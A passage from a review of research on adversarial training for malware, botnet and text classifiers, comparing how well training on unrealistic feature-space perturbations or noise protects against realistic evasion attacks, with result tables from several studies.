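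| Offensive tweets | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 |
| News | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 |
| Neris botnet | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

On text, training on misspellings gave between a third and just over half of the improvement that training on synonyms gave. On botnet traffic, training on PGD examples worked as well as training on the realistic attack. On Windows malware, training on PGD examples barely helped, with a gain of 0.58 percentage points, or about six of some 1,070 files.

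The botnet result is less conclusive than it looks. FENCE alters feature vectors, not network traffic, so the test is only as realistic as the rules built into the attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues also did not report the false-positive rate at the detector's threshold, so the detector may simply have begun to flag more traffic. The AUC on Neris hardly changed, from 97.5 to 97.3 per cent, but this does not rule out that explanation because AUC does not depend on the threshold.

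The malware comparison favoured realistic training because AIMED generated both its training examples and the test examples. PGD was also at a disadvantage because it needs gradients, which a random forest detector doesn't have, so Dyrmishi and colleagues had to compute its vectors on a separate neural network. MoEvA2 needs no gradient, but retraining on its vectors still slightly lowered detection of the rewritten programs, to 75.75 per cent with the file-format rules and 75.35 per cent without them.

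Dyrmishi and colleagues also quadrupled the number of misspelled texts and the number of unrealistic malware vectors, but neither increase brought the models closer to those trained on realistic examples. If noisy copies give no protection against a realistic attack, then making more of them probably won't help much.

### When the cheap examples were enough

To explain the differences between tasks, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes themselves. They measured whether two attacks moved an input in the same direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They measured how far an attack moved the input with a ratio they called aggressiveness:

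aggressiveness = D(x, x′) / D(x, x*)

D is the L2 distance, x is the original input and x′ is the altered input. The reference point x* is the nearest original example of the attacker's target class that the model classifies correctly. A value of 1 means that x′ is as far from x as x* is.

| Test data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
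| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

"On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks" concluded that unrealistic examples are useful for training only when they move inputs in the same direction as realistic ones, about as far, and by changing the same features. On the Neris botnet traffic, for instance, the unrealistic attack (PGD) and the realistic one (FENCE) both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from one network port.

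These conditions separate malware from the other tasks, but they don't explain why PGD worked fully on botnets while misspellings worked only partly on text. The cosine similarities are about the same. Judging by distance, misspellings should have worked better than PGD, because the two text attacks moved inputs almost equally far, whereas FENCE moved Neris traffic four times as far as PGD did. Dyrmishi and colleagues offer a better explanation for text, which is that the synonym examples were more widely spread and reached regions that the misspellings missed. With only three tasks, the conditions are best used as a warning that simulated changes probably won't help if they look nothing like realistic ones.

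Gaussian noise is barely aligned with the changes that realistic attacks make. The cosine similarity between a noise vector and any fixed direction averages zero and is typically about 1/√n in size, where n is the number of features. For the Windows detector, which has 24,222 features, that is about 0.006. PGD's vectors had a similarity of 0.39 to the realistic changes, yet training on them gave almost no protection.

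However, noise training also discourages a model from relying on a single feature, which could have helped against the botnet attacks because they concentrated on very few features. None of these studies tested this, so the botnet result leaves open whether Gaussian noise is useful.

### Features that a PDF attack has to leave alone

Text, traffic and programs differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2019) considered only PDFs and studied two kinds of malware detector. Structure-based detectors examine how a document's internal parts fit together, while content-based detectors use properties such as the document's metadata and the amounts of various kinds of content.

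Training on optimised feature-space attacks protected the content-based detectors against realisable attacks, but had limited success with the structure-based ones. So whether such training protects against realisable attacks depends on the features a detector uses as well as on the type of object.

Tong and colleagues then identified conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the file's malicious function. They stopped the simulated attack from altering these features, which significantly improved the robustness of both kinds of detector. The simulation stayed in feature space, so training needed no rewritten PDFs.

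The same idea applies to Gaussian noise. If the defender adds noise only to a set S of features, Bishop's penalty covers only those features:

(σ²/2) × average of Σᵢ∈S (∂y/∂xᵢ)²

For the four-feature PDF detector, the squared weights are 4, 1, 1 and 1. Adding noise to every feature puts five sevenths of the penalty on scripts and attached files, which the attacker in the example could not remove. Adding noise only to pages and fonts puts the whole penalty on the features the attacker used for padding.

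Suppose this halves the weights on pages and fonts and the malicious file still scores 0.6. The padding now lowers the score by 0.35 instead of 0.7, and the detector catches the file. The drawback is that length also lowers the score of a long, harmless form by less. Tong and colleagues used optimised attacks, so the benefit from noise is only predicted from the mathematics. But Li follows similar reasoning in adding noise only to the features that a traffic sender controls.

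### Android malware and the closest test of random noise

In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison on Android apps, and one of their training methods was random. They retrained each detector on altered versions of 40 malicious apps, then tested it on 100 others that a realisable attack had modified. They define evasion robustness as the share of these 100 apps that the detector still caught.

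The study covers three detectors. Drebin, which Pierazzi and colleagues also attacked, uses binary features that record which permissions, function calls and other items an app contains. Drebin-DNN gives the same features to a neural network. MaMaDroid uses real-valued features that describe how control passes between parts of an app's code, and Berger and colleagues tried it with several learning algorithms.

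One feature-space method, coordinate greedy, searches for changes that lower the detector's score while keeping the total change small. The other, salt-and-pepper noise, sets randomly chosen features to their minimum or maximum until the detector makes a mistake. The realisable attacks altered an app's code, its manifest (the file that lists its permissions) or the structure of its code, and each type had two versions. The table gives evasion robustness in per cent.

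| Detector and attack | Not retrained | Coordinate greedy | Salt-and-pepper | Realisable attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, code 1 | 65 | 80 | 69 | 90 |
| Drebin, code 2 | 80 | 78 | 85 | 92 |
| Drebin, manifest 1 | 42 | 53 | 55 | 88 |
| Drebin, manifest 2 | 47 | 59 | 53 | 84 |
| Drebin-DNN, code 1 | 77 | 74 | 78 | 80 |
| Drebin-DNN, code 2 | 84 | 84 | 83 | 84 |
| Drebin-DNN, manifest 1 | 61 | 50 | 62 | 88 |
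| Drebin-DNN, manifest 2 | 59 | 51 | 63 | 81 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest, structure 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest, structure 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| MaMaDroid, nearest neighbour, structure 1 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 80 |
| MaMaDroid, nearest neighbour, structure 2 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 96 |

The nearest-neighbour version of MaMaDroid gives each app the label of the most similar app in its training set. Retraining it on the two feature-space attacks gave evasion robustness of 0 and 41 per cent. Retraining it on the realisable attack gave 80 per cent in one test and 96 per cent in the other.

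Over the eight tests on Drebin and Drebin-DNN, retraining on the realisable attack raised evasion robustness by an average of 21.5 points, compared with 4.1 for salt-and-pepper noise and 1.8 for coordinate greedy. The random method did slightly better than the optimised one, but both gains are small for a test with 100 apps. Berger and colleagues measured the original Drebin-DNN twice against each attack, and the two results differed by one to three points.

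Retraining on optimised changes could also reduce detection. Drebin-DNN caught 11 fewer of the 100 apps with an altered manifest after it was retrained on changes generated by coordinate greedy. Berger and colleagues suggest that such retraining can bias a detector towards unrealistic data. The problem does not show up in the AUC on unaltered apps, which stayed at about 99 per cent for every version of Drebin and Drebin-DNN.

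Salt-and-pepper noise is the closest of these methods to Gaussian noise, but two differences should make it more useful in training. It flips binary features completely, as an attacker does, and it continues until the detector errs, so the added examples are ones the detector misclassified. If random flips gained only about four points, small Gaussian changes to the same features would probably gain no more.

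The 41 per cent result is an exception that may depend on the learning algorithm, since the same salt-and-pepper noise left evasion robustness at zero with random forests and decision trees. A nearest-neighbour detector can catch a rewritten app if any malicious training copy lies closer to it than every harmless app. Salt-and-pepper noise makes this more likely by scattering copies far from their originals. Gaussian copies with a small σ stay near their originals and would cover less of the space.

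*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) also tested choosing features at random. It trained Android detectors on vectors with up to 100 altered features. Some runs altered the features to which the loss was most sensitive, and others altered randomly chosen features. In both cases the gradient determined whether to raise or lower each feature, so the perturbations were not random noise even when the features were chosen at random.

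Without this training, the network detected 15.3 per cent of malware vectors after an attack changed 25 features, 11.4 per cent after 50 changes and 5.2 per cent after 100. The best versions trained on sensitive features detected about 38, 20 and 10 per cent. The best versions trained on randomly picked features appear to have detected about 28, 15 and 10 per cent, if the percentages that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues give are ratios to the ordinary network's results. Any other reading would mean that random features worked better, which contradicts their conclusion that sensitive features worked best.

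Picking the features at random therefore kept much of the gain, as long as the gradient set the direction of each change. But the researchers relaxed their limit on false alarms for this comparison. One of the best networks trained on sensitive features wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of harmless apps, compared with 0.4 per cent for the ordinary network, and this higher rate could account for some of the improvement. The comparison also used only feature-space attacks, so it does not show whether either gain carries over to real apps.

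Their detectors use 1,461,078 binary features. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to every feature typically moves a sample a Euclidean distance of about 121, roughly 12 times as far as an attack that flips 100 features. But on average, the noise would push fewer than one feature per noisy copy past the halfway point between 0 and 1.

Gaussian noise probably gives little protection against realistic attacks on Android detectors with binary features. This inference is fairly strong and rests on a test of random noise that resembles an attacker's changes more closely than Gaussian noise does. The inference is weak for network traffic, because many traffic features take a wide range of values and, in the one direct comparison, training on PGD's unrealistic changes protected the botnet detectors completely.

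### Two kinds of attack in one competition

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a research network, ran a competition at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. One track tested Android malware detectors on altered feature vectors, and the other tested them on altered apps. To qualify for either track, a detector had to flag no more than 1 per cent of harmless apps. No such limit was reported for the botnet and Drebin experiments.

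Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organisers tested them on 5,000 harmless and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. The table gives the percentage of malware detected. Both attacks could alter at most 100 features.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Unaltered malware | Altered vectors | Altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98 | 78.3 | 19.9 | 77.7 |
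| Sec-SVM | 0.44 | 75.4 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| SVM-CB | 0.82 | 75.4 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| C-PCT | 0.40 | 59.6 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| Drebin | 0.36 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

DeepTrust won the track with altered vectors. It was not an official entrant in the track with altered apps, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that its detection rate fell by only 0.6 points there, which is eight of the 1,250 malicious apps. Its networks had trained on optimised changes to vectors, not on rewritten apps. This is the best recent evidence that feature-space training can protect against realisable attacks, and it conflicts with Berger and colleagues' poor results.

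For training, Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues made only changes that should leave an app working, which often meant adding features but not removing them. Berger and colleagues instead simulated attacks that ignored what the features meant. This difference fits Tong and colleagues' finding that simulated attacks are more useful when they respect conserved features. DeepTrust also had far more training data than 40 malicious apps.

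Some of DeepTrust's success may not come from its training examples. It passes each app through a sequence of two differently trained networks and an anomaly detector, and it softens the labels for one of the networks. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues don't report how well a single adversarially trained network did on altered apps, so it is unknown how much the training contributed.

The attackers who altered vectors knew the features and could see the detector's scores, while those who altered apps knew neither the model nor its features. DeepTrust's 77.7 per cent therefore reflects a less informed attacker as well as a more realistic one.

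The other entries show that a detector's score on altered vectors can be a poor guide to its score on altered apps. C-PCT, a network designed for data that arrive in stages, caught almost none of the altered vectors but more than a third of the altered apps. Sec-SVM did better than C-PCT on vectors but caught only a third as many altered apps. Anyone choosing between the two by their vector scores would have picked Sec-SVM, which was easier to evade with an altered app. However, C-PCT missed more unaltered malware.

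### Realistic training has limits too

Training on one realisable attack does not guarantee protection against another. When Berger and colleagues retrained Drebin-DNN on attacks that altered an app's code, its detection of apps with an altered manifest fell by five to seven points. Retraining on either manifest attack improved detection of all four attacks. For PDF malware, Tong and colleagues found that feature-space training gave broader protection than tuning a detector to one realisable attack. Training on simulated changes can therefore protect better than training on a realisable attack if the simulated changes cover more of what attackers might do.

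McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, examined how much the variety of the training examples matters. They hardened seven Android detectors using two realisable attacks that drew on the same set of permitted modifications. APG, from the work of Pierazzi and colleagues, greedily chooses modifications for each app. REPLICANT learns a general strategy by trial and error. After 15 rounds of training, the attacks succeeded on the following percentages of malware, averaged over the seven detectors:

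| Training examples from | Success of REPLICANT | Success of APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| APG | 62.4 | 35.6 |

Training on REPLICANT's examples protected well against both attacks, but training on APG's examples often protected only against APG. A random forest trained on APG's examples let through 7.8 per cent of APG's modified apps and 77.4 per cent of REPLICANT's.

McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to APG repeatedly using a small group of modifications, whereas REPLICANT tries many combinations while it learns. Zantedeschi and colleagues also argued for variety when they recommended noise in many directions. But REPLICANT's variety comes from changes that an attacker could make to a working app, and Gaussian noise does not provide such changes.

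The hardening also reduced performance on unaltered apps. In the first month of testing, the average F1 score on these apps was 80.4 per cent for the original detectors, 77.3 after training on APG's examples and 74.8 after training on REPLICANT's. However, the more robust detectors held up slightly better as apps changed over the next three years.

In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained detectors against only half of the permitted modifications. REPLICANT succeeded on 8.7 per cent of malware when limited to that half, and on 91.3 per cent when it could use the full set. The training gave the detectors little protection against the other modifications, even though these were of the same general kind.

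None of these detectors trained on altered feature vectors, so the experiment does not measure how well training on simulated changes carries over to realistic attacks. It still makes it less likely that Gaussian noise helps in general, since most malware could evade even the realistically trained detectors once the attacker had new options. The comparison is indirect, because noise reduces a model's sensitivity to every feature instead of training it on particular modifications.

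In October 2025, researchers similarly reported that changes to network traffic itself defeated several feature-space defences, including a certified one. The certificate, like those from BARS, covers only changes inside a stated region, so this result does not disprove it.
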